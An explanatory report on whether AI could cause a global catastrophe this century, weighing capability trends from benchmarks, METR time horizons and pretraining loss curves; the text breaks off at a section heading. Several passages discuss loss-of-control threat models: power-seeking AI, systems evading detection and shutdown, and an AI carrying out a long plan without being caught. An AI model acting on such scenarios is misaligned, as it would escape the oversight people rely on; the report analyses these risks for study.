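# AI capability growth, the incentives behind it, and the risk of catastrophe this century

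## The argument in four steps and the terms it uses

Many researchers, and some of the people who run AI companies, think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe before 2100. Their reasoning often starts from two trends: AI systems are improving quickly, and companies and governments have strong reasons to go on improving them. Laid out in order, the argument runs like this:

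1. The capabilities of AI systems are growing fast, and the growth may be accelerating. (A capability is what a system can do when its users get the best out of it, as distinct from what it is inclined to do.)
2. Profit, and rivalry between companies and between states, will keep the growth going.
3. Systems able to do enormous harm will therefore arrive before protection against them is ready.
4. The chance of a catastrophe before 2100 is therefore substantial.

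People can measure how fast AI improves and how much money goes into it, but they can't measure in the same way whether protection will be ready in time, or what would follow if it were not. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks a similar argument into six premises. The two measurable trends bear directly on only two of them, that powerful AI systems able to plan will become affordable to build and that there will be strong incentives to build them. The other four are that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use, that some of the systems in use will seek power in harmful ways, that this will grow until humanity has lost control, and that this loss of control would be an existential catastrophe. A reader could accept everything about growth and incentives and still reject any of these four.

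Each of the four claims can fail separately. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity might survive, any one of which would be enough. The science might prove too hard, so that growth stops well short of dangerous systems. Humanity might ban further development, ending growth despite the profits on offer. Very powerful systems might arrive but do no great harm because their goals do not lead them to. Or some might have goals that would lead them to do great harm, but people can reliably detect and disable them. How reassuring this is depends on whether the four ways would fail independently. They may not, because the rivalry that makes a ban hard to agree on could also cut the time developers spend on testing.

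The conclusion can be wrong even if dangerous systems arrive before the protection. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a harmful event ends a civilisation only if it spreads, outpaces attempts to stop it and then prevents recovery, and that evidence for one of these stages is not evidence for the next. People live in many places and in very different conditions, which makes killing all of them much harder than causing a disaster.

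### Where the argument comes from

The idea that AI could speed up its own progress is older than the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and added that people would need the machine to be docile enough to tell them how to control it.

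*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that the first AI project to get far enough ahead might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world, and that a machine with badly chosen goals might be the one to use it. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) compared AI with other threats to humanity's future. Ord's best guess for the next hundred years was a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI whose goals conflict with human ones, against 1 in 30 from pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war.

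Much of this thinking came before chatbots. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord conceded that the classic scenario does not directly fit language models, because a system that produces text is not inherently an agent pursuing a goal. That is less reassuring now that developers routinely give language models tools and memory and set them to work on long tasks.

### How developers build a frontier model

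A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers give it its abilities by training it, not by writing them in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two main stages of training.

In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. With text, it predicts what comes next, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Researchers track progress by the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not particularly good at being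 useful.

Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. Sometimes people judge the answers, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check them, so developers can run huge numbers of attempts without waiting for a human.

Both stages use compute, which means either the amount of calculation or the hardware that performs it. Running the finished model also uses compute, especially if the model reasons at length before it answers. Developers can improve a model with more compute in pretraining, more in reinforcement learning, more thinking time, or better methods that get more from the same hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that during 2025 more of the gains came from the later stages and from thinking time than from size. Slower gains from one of these sources would not show that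 AI progress as a whole had slowed. Progress also depends on somebody wanting to spend money on compute, which connects the first two claims of the argument.

### Fast growth and acceleration

Growth can be very fast without accelerating. Suppose the longest task an AI system can manage takes a skilled person one hour, and consider two hypothetical futures.

| Year | Steady growth: task length | Doublings so far | Accelerating growth: task length | Doublings so far |
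|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 1 hour | 0 |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1 | 2 hours | 1 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 8 hours | 3 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 3 | 64 hours | 6 |
| 4 | 16 hours | 4 | 1,024 hours | 10 |

On an ordinary graph, where each extra hour takes up the same height, both futures curve upwards and appear to accelerate. On a logarithmic graph, each *doubling* takes up the same height. Steady growth is a straight line there, because task length doubles once a year. The accelerating future still curves upwards, because task length doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and so on. In the sections that follow, acceleration means a rise in the rate of progress. For a quantity that grows by doubling, this appears as an upward curve on a logarithmic graph.

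The two futures are identical after one year, and real measurements are noisier than these numbers, so a short record isn't enough to distinguish them. The argument doesn't strictly need acceleration, because steady doubling also reaches 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work. It does so in year 10 instead of year 4, which gives the world six more years to prepare.

### What counts as a catastrophe

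In this report, a catastrophe is an event or process that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, unless a study defines it otherwise. At today's population, that is over 800 million deaths. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, used this threshold in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Even the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million of roughly 1.8 billion people (3% to 6%), would fall below it.

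Other studies use a far lower threshold for catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Covid-19 easily meets that definition. A financial disaster in which nobody died could also meet it, since $100 billion is only about five times the cybercrime losses that the FBI recorded for 2025. MIT's experts gave most of the AI risks they considered at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but they were using this lower threshold, not forecasting hundreds of millions of deaths.

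Even within one panel, risk estimates depend on how catastrophe is defined. The median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same date was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's control over its future. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. An AI takeover that left everyone alive and comfortable, but permanently unable to decide anything important, would be existential even though it fell far short of the 10% threshold for a catastrophe. Someone who thinks such a takeover is more likely than such a war can therefore consistently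 give a higher probability to "existential catastrophe" than to "catastrophe".

Philosophers also disagree about which outcomes count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define the term by the loss of humanity's potential or by the loss of expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability. Cappelen and colleagues exclude cases in which AI systems hold political control but people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives, and they consider a period of a few thousand years. Carlsmith counts disempowerment, but only up to 2070. The popular shorthand "p(doom)" has no agreed meaning either, so two people who both say "10%" may disagree completely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean extinction by it, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over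 society.

### Routes to harm

Writers on the subject mostly worry about four routes.

- **Loss of control.** An AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and people cannot stop it.
- **Deliberate misuse.** A person or group uses AI to build a weapon, such as an engineered virus, or to attack the systems that a society depends on.
- **War between states.** AI makes a major war more likely, for instance because one state fears that a rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead.
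- **Seizure of power.** A small group uses its control of advanced AI to take over a country or the world, and nobody can remove it afterwards.

Loss of control has the longest literature. Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable system that plans ahead would have a reason to acquire it even if nobody wanted it to. Developers also select systems for how they behave in tests without directly setting their objectives, which adds to the worry. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match what people intend. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, expects a permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence before alignment is more robust, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

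The argument that an AI race could lead to war is more contested. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have gone to war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but also gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI helped one state locate another's nuclear weapons, the second state would have to take ambiguous warnings of an attack more seriously, with less time to check them.

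Some scenarios don't require any person or AI to intend harm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an economy that machines gradually come to run for one another, until solar panels are a more profitable use of land than crops and most people starve. The paper presents this speculative scenario as a possibility, not a forecast. The 10% definition could miss such a decline if it took decades.

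### How profit and rivalry raise the risk

Profit and rivalry cause harm only indirectly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes racing as an "amplifier" that makes other dangers more likely and more severe. It can do this by changing when dangerous systems arrive, how many parties have them, and how careful those parties are.

Protection takes time to build, so the speed of AI progress matters. Optimists and pessimists in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki write the problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences and C_control is society's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. But the two have no common unit, and a gap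 can be safe while it widens or too large while it stays constant. Showing that AI is improving quickly is therefore not enough to show that protection will come too late.

The number of parties matters because small risks add up. If twenty developers each independently run a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Capabilities also spread after somebody reaches them. In a method called distillation, developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have obtained highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Wide access increases the risk of misuse most. Very few people want to release a deadly virus, Ord notes, but the chance that someone will do it rises as more people become able to.

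The incentives most directly affect how careful developers are. A company that takes a risk with a powerful system keeps the profit if all goes well, while most of the harm from a disaster falls on other people. Economists call such harm an externality, and Carlsmith compares it to carbon emissions. Competition makes the problem worse because rivals can catch up while a company spends time on safety. A developer that would prefer to be careful may decide that it would fall too far behind, and its rivals then face the same choice under more pressure.

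Competition does not have to lead to recklessness. Customers won't buy a cleaning robot that kills their pets, and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Drug companies compete to be first, but they have not kept lowering their safety standards to win. Carlsmith suggests that regulation, legal liability and market forces may explain this. According to MIT's study, comparable mechanisms for AI are still just emerging or absent.

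## What benchmarks and training loss show about acceleration

The argument starts from the claim that AI capabilities are growing fast and may be accelerating, which researchers can check more directly than the rest of the argument. The best evidence comes from an index that combines many tests, estimates of how long a task an AI system can complete, and the pretraining loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026. Progress clearly sped up around 2024. It is harder to tell whether it sped up again in 2026, because the sharpest change appears in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which is a poor guide to what a finished model can do.

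### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Each one is informative only for a while, because almost every model fails at first and almost every model succeeds later. To track progress for longer, the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The formula in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for a mathematics index that works on the same principle, is:

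chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model three units above it has a 95% chance.

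ECI applies this to whole benchmarks, so each benchmark has one difficulty and one discrimination. Epoch then estimates the model abilities, benchmark difficulties and discriminations that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. This lets Epoch compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every a. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

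Epoch AI finds that the best score on this scale has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Among models that do not reason in this way, the best score rose by 6 points a year. An improvement as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 takes about 17 months at the faster rate and 40 months at the slower one.

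The top score was 162.5 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

A score of 174 is above the trend. Growth of 14 points a year from the first reasoning model, o1-mini, which scored 136.6, would give about 167 for November 2026. The rise since June, 11.5 points in five months, is a rate of nearly 28 points a year. But the scores are imprecise. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in (GPT-5.2 moved from 152.0 to 153.3 between two editions). A couple of strong releases don't yet establish a faster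 trend, but they are a reason to watch the index closely in 2027.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the "time horizon" of AI models. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how METR estimates it. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete each of a set of tasks, from seconds to many hours. They then estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

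The second step uses the same logistic curve as ECI, with the logarithm of the human working time in place of difficulty:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%. A ten-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. It does not mean that the model works for ten hours, or that it can be trusted with any ten-hour job.

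METR's original estimate was that horizons doubled every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The difference is larger than it sounds:

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 12/7 = 1.7 | 2^1.7 ≈ 3.3 times | about 11 times |
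| 3.6 months | 12/3.6 = 3.3 | 2^3.3 ≈ 10 times | about 100 times |

The leading time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach up to 27 hours. That is a doubling roughly every four months, though METR switched to new, harder tasks in between.

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the task set METR introduced for that year, estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly from a small base. In November, growth was still about tenfold a year. The time horizon therefore gives good evidence that growth has been faster since 2024, but little evidence that it kept accelerating during 2026.

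METR's original analysis took the average time of successful human attempts and treated it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

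Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic graph without tilting it. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler gives one possible example, which the public data can't rule out. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are for an ordinary professional.

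### Epoch's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested how well different curves predicted results that had not been used to fit them. This is a harder test than fitting past data, because a flexible enough curve will fit almost any data.

Epoch compared eight candidate curves. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and for the rest, and a third was a straight line that could bend once. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the results available up to a given date, used it to predict the next six months, and measured the error. It then added one more result and repeated the process.

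Epoch did this for four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line could fit the logarithm of the time horizon best only if the doubling time had not changed.

The pair of lines was the best overall predictor of ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, and predicted all three better than the single straight line did. It shows a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, after which they improved two to three times as fast as other models. The conclusion held when Epoch used only record-setting models, when it used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and when it converted the data to daily values. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on fewer reasoning models, put the speed-up at 90% for ECI from April 2024 and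 40% for the time horizon from October 2024.

Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted progress best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at these conditions. Epoch may also have missed a speed-up, since it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

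The test is strong evidence against the view that progress has continued at one steady rate since 2023, but much weaker evidence about what kind of acceleration took place. On each measure, several of the smoothly rising curves did almost as well as the pair of lines. The choice between them matters for forecasts, because two straight lines imply a single change of pace, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that the pace will keep rising. The pair of lines also benefited somewhat from hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 would have known to sort models by whether they reason.

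Trends for individual companies favour the single change of pace. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running page of notes, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break in ECI came from OpenAI, whose models sped up, overtook the others and so became the trend. On this account, Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two only in late 2025. Epoch's scores fit this reasonably well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between June 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. If each company gets one such boost when it masters large-scale reinforcement learning, two boosts at different times can look like continuous acceleration of the whole field. The alternative is that Anthropic's later break came from AI systems helping to build their successors, which would be much more worrying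 because that process could repeat.

### How far the benchmark trends can be trusted

ECI has no natural unit, so it isn't obvious that "twice as fast" means anything. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that benchmark data can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A small increase in score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. On this view, the question of whether capabilities are accelerating has no answer until someone finds a scale on which equal distances represent equal gains.

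This objection is right about gradual acceleration. Stretching the top of any scale turns a straight line into an upward curve, and compressing it does the opposite. The objection is weaker against evidence of a sudden break. Suppose true capability is a smooth but unknown function of ECI. Models released just before and just after the break have nearly the same score, so the function stretches both by nearly the same amount. If the rate of increase in ECI suddenly doubles, the rate of increase in true capability doubles too, whatever the function is. The objection therefore matters most for the question that Epoch's test left open, whether 2024 brought a sharp break or was part of a continuing curve.

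Time horizons do have a unit, hours of human labour, but going from one hour to two isn't necessarily as big an advance as going from ten to twenty. Agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence than it might be because, as the essay points out, both may contain the same measurement artefact.

Another limitation is that all three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. These subjects suit reinforcement learning best, and companies have deliberately targeted them. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour horizon comes from tasks with checkable answers.

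Even in programming, passing a test doesn't guarantee good work. In March 2026, researchers reported in METR's *Notes*, a page of informal updates, that software project maintainers had reviewed AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. This lowers any estimate of how useful the models are, but it affects the growth rate only if the share of unacceptable work is changing, and a single measurement can't show whether it is.

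Saturation has the opposite effect. When a model's ability is far above a question's difficulty, the logistic curve is nearly flat, so a large gain in ability produces a tiny gain in score. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems in Epoch's mathematics index, saturated in about fourteen months. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025, and QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. At that score, the remaining problems can't distinguish a slightly better model from a vastly better one. Unless Epoch keeps adding harder benchmarks, ECI will tend to understate progress by the best models. METR has the same problem with time horizons, because measuring longer ones requires finding tasks that take skilled people weeks and paying them to do the work.

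A model can also score well on a benchmark but perform unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its failures.

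Small error rates compound quickly. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would answer the same question correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). Whether best performance or reliability matters more depends on the danger. Someone using AI to design a weapon can try many times and keep the one success, so best performance matters more. An AI system carrying out a long plan without being caught would need to be reliable at every step, so a 50% time horizon would greatly overstate the length of plan it could manage.

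### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

Benchmarks test finished models. Pretraining loss measures an earlier stage, and its great attraction is that it does not saturate in the same way. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to the fourth. They do this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

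loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 40%, that token contributes −ln 0.4 = 0.92 to the average loss. A probability of 100% would contribute 0. The average loss is also called log-perplexity.

Developers rely on loss because it falls in a regular way as they use more resources. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this scaling law:

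L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss left with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added when the model is too small and when there is too little data. Researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by training smaller models, which lets them forecast the loss of a very expensive run before they pay for it.

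Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With those values, and with compute divided sensibly between model size and data, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above E. If this excess loss starts at 1, it falls by 0.30, then by 0.21, then by 0.15. A company that multiplies its compute by ten at regular intervals should therefore see its loss curve gradually flatten.

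### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's curve did the opposite. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that AI developers need a shared measure of progress as a basis for safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token was about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

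METR's researchers fitted two joined straight lines to data on pretraining loss. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). They left out an unreleased model with an even lower loss. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten.

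The bend is large, but the slow period before it was unusual. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining was about as strong in GPT-5.2 as it had been in GPT-4 almost three years earlier. Over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year. The pace in 2026 is about three times that average, which is still fast but much less dramatic than seven times.

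In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and finally used the extra compute it had accumulated. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks a more exciting explanation should be accepted only if it is better than this one.

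The backlog explanation fits the timing of the bend. If it is right, the steep fall should end when the backlog runs out. There is no sign of that yet in OpenAI's unreleased November model, which has a loss of 0.732 compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, though this is only one model.

There are also doubts about the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the test sample was small and that Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact, though the blog doubts this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. The newer method packs more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the graph would understate progress between those two models, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. Because the sample consists entirely of code, a company could also lower this loss just by putting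 more code in its training data.

### Anthropic's curve as a check

If OpenAI's bend came from a backlog of its own, other companies should not have the same bend at the same time. Anthropic supplied a comparison on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. The Chinese technology outlet behind 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) listed many of the values:

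| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's losses look far lower than OpenAI's only because the two companies used different test data, so the levels can't be used to judge whose models are better.

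On these figures, any acceleration at Anthropic is much smaller than OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, then roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, between Mythos Preview and the unreleased November model. This comparison overstates the recent rate, because it dates the newest model by when Anthropic had it and the older ones by when they were released. Anthropic's unreleased models can be well ahead of its released ones. In August it already had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238, while Fable 5.1, released that month, had a loss of 0.248.

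METR's reading is similar. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises an update in which METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggested that this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This is roughly what we would expect from the backlog explanation, but it doesn't rule out a smaller speed-up common to both companies.

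Compute alone is unlikely to explain either curve. According to Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, fewer than outsiders tend to assume. Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. Researchers have thus been improving the scaling law's constants as well as increasing N and D, and the law does not predict how quickly the constants will keep improving.

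### Why loss bent and the capability indices did not

The measures changed pace at different times:

| Measure | Slower rate | Faster rate | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best score | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2024 |
| METR time horizon | doubling every 7 months | doubling every 3.6 months | 2024 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | falling 0.022 a year | falling 0.156 a year | February 2026 |

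If lower loss simply meant a more capable model, ECI should have bent upwards in early 2026, and it did not. Nor did METR's own capability index. Comparing OpenAI's losses with Epoch's scores for the same models gives a good idea why:

| OpenAI model | Released | Pretraining loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137.6 |
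| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 147.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | about 174 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the ECI score rose by 18 points in eleven months, while the loss barely changed. Those gains came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, which happen after pretraining and so don't affect the loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but was less capable. Kaplan makes the same comparison with Anthropic's internal version of ECI, on which GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on it.

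The source of OpenAI's progress changed more than its speed. OpenAI's ECI scores rose by about 20 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, while training loss was flat, and by about 17 points a year from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a period that includes the steep fall in loss.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation along these lines on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. ECI and METR's index let models write a great deal, so a model that gets better at using this text can score higher even if its pretraining loss stays the same. The proportions in which OpenAI's models have relied on better pretraining and better use of output tokens have changed over time. Gains from longer reasoning could have kept the indices rising while pretraining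 stalled, and better pretraining could then have kept them rising as those gains slowed.

METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a note that had less review than its research reports. The explanation fits OpenAI's scores well, but a direct test would need models with different losses, each allowed to write the same amount. If it is right, the 2026 bend in loss greatly exaggerates the acceleration in capability, which was already improving rapidly in the years before, when loss was flat.

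Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of the progress that loss misses, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose over time an estimated 52% as fast as the overall trend for the best downloadable reasoning models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, about half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' private models.

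This makes forecasts from loss hard to interpret. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from its unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four, which means early 2027. That rate is based on less than a year of data, so the date could easily be wrong. It is even less certain what a model at 0.70 could do. When the graph came out, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

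## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, but benchmark scores alone can't show whether its own AI systems were the cause. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 investigating this. It concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Experiments on smaller research tasks also suggest that recent models help, though by much less than the twelvefold gain reported by Anthropic's staff.

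### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

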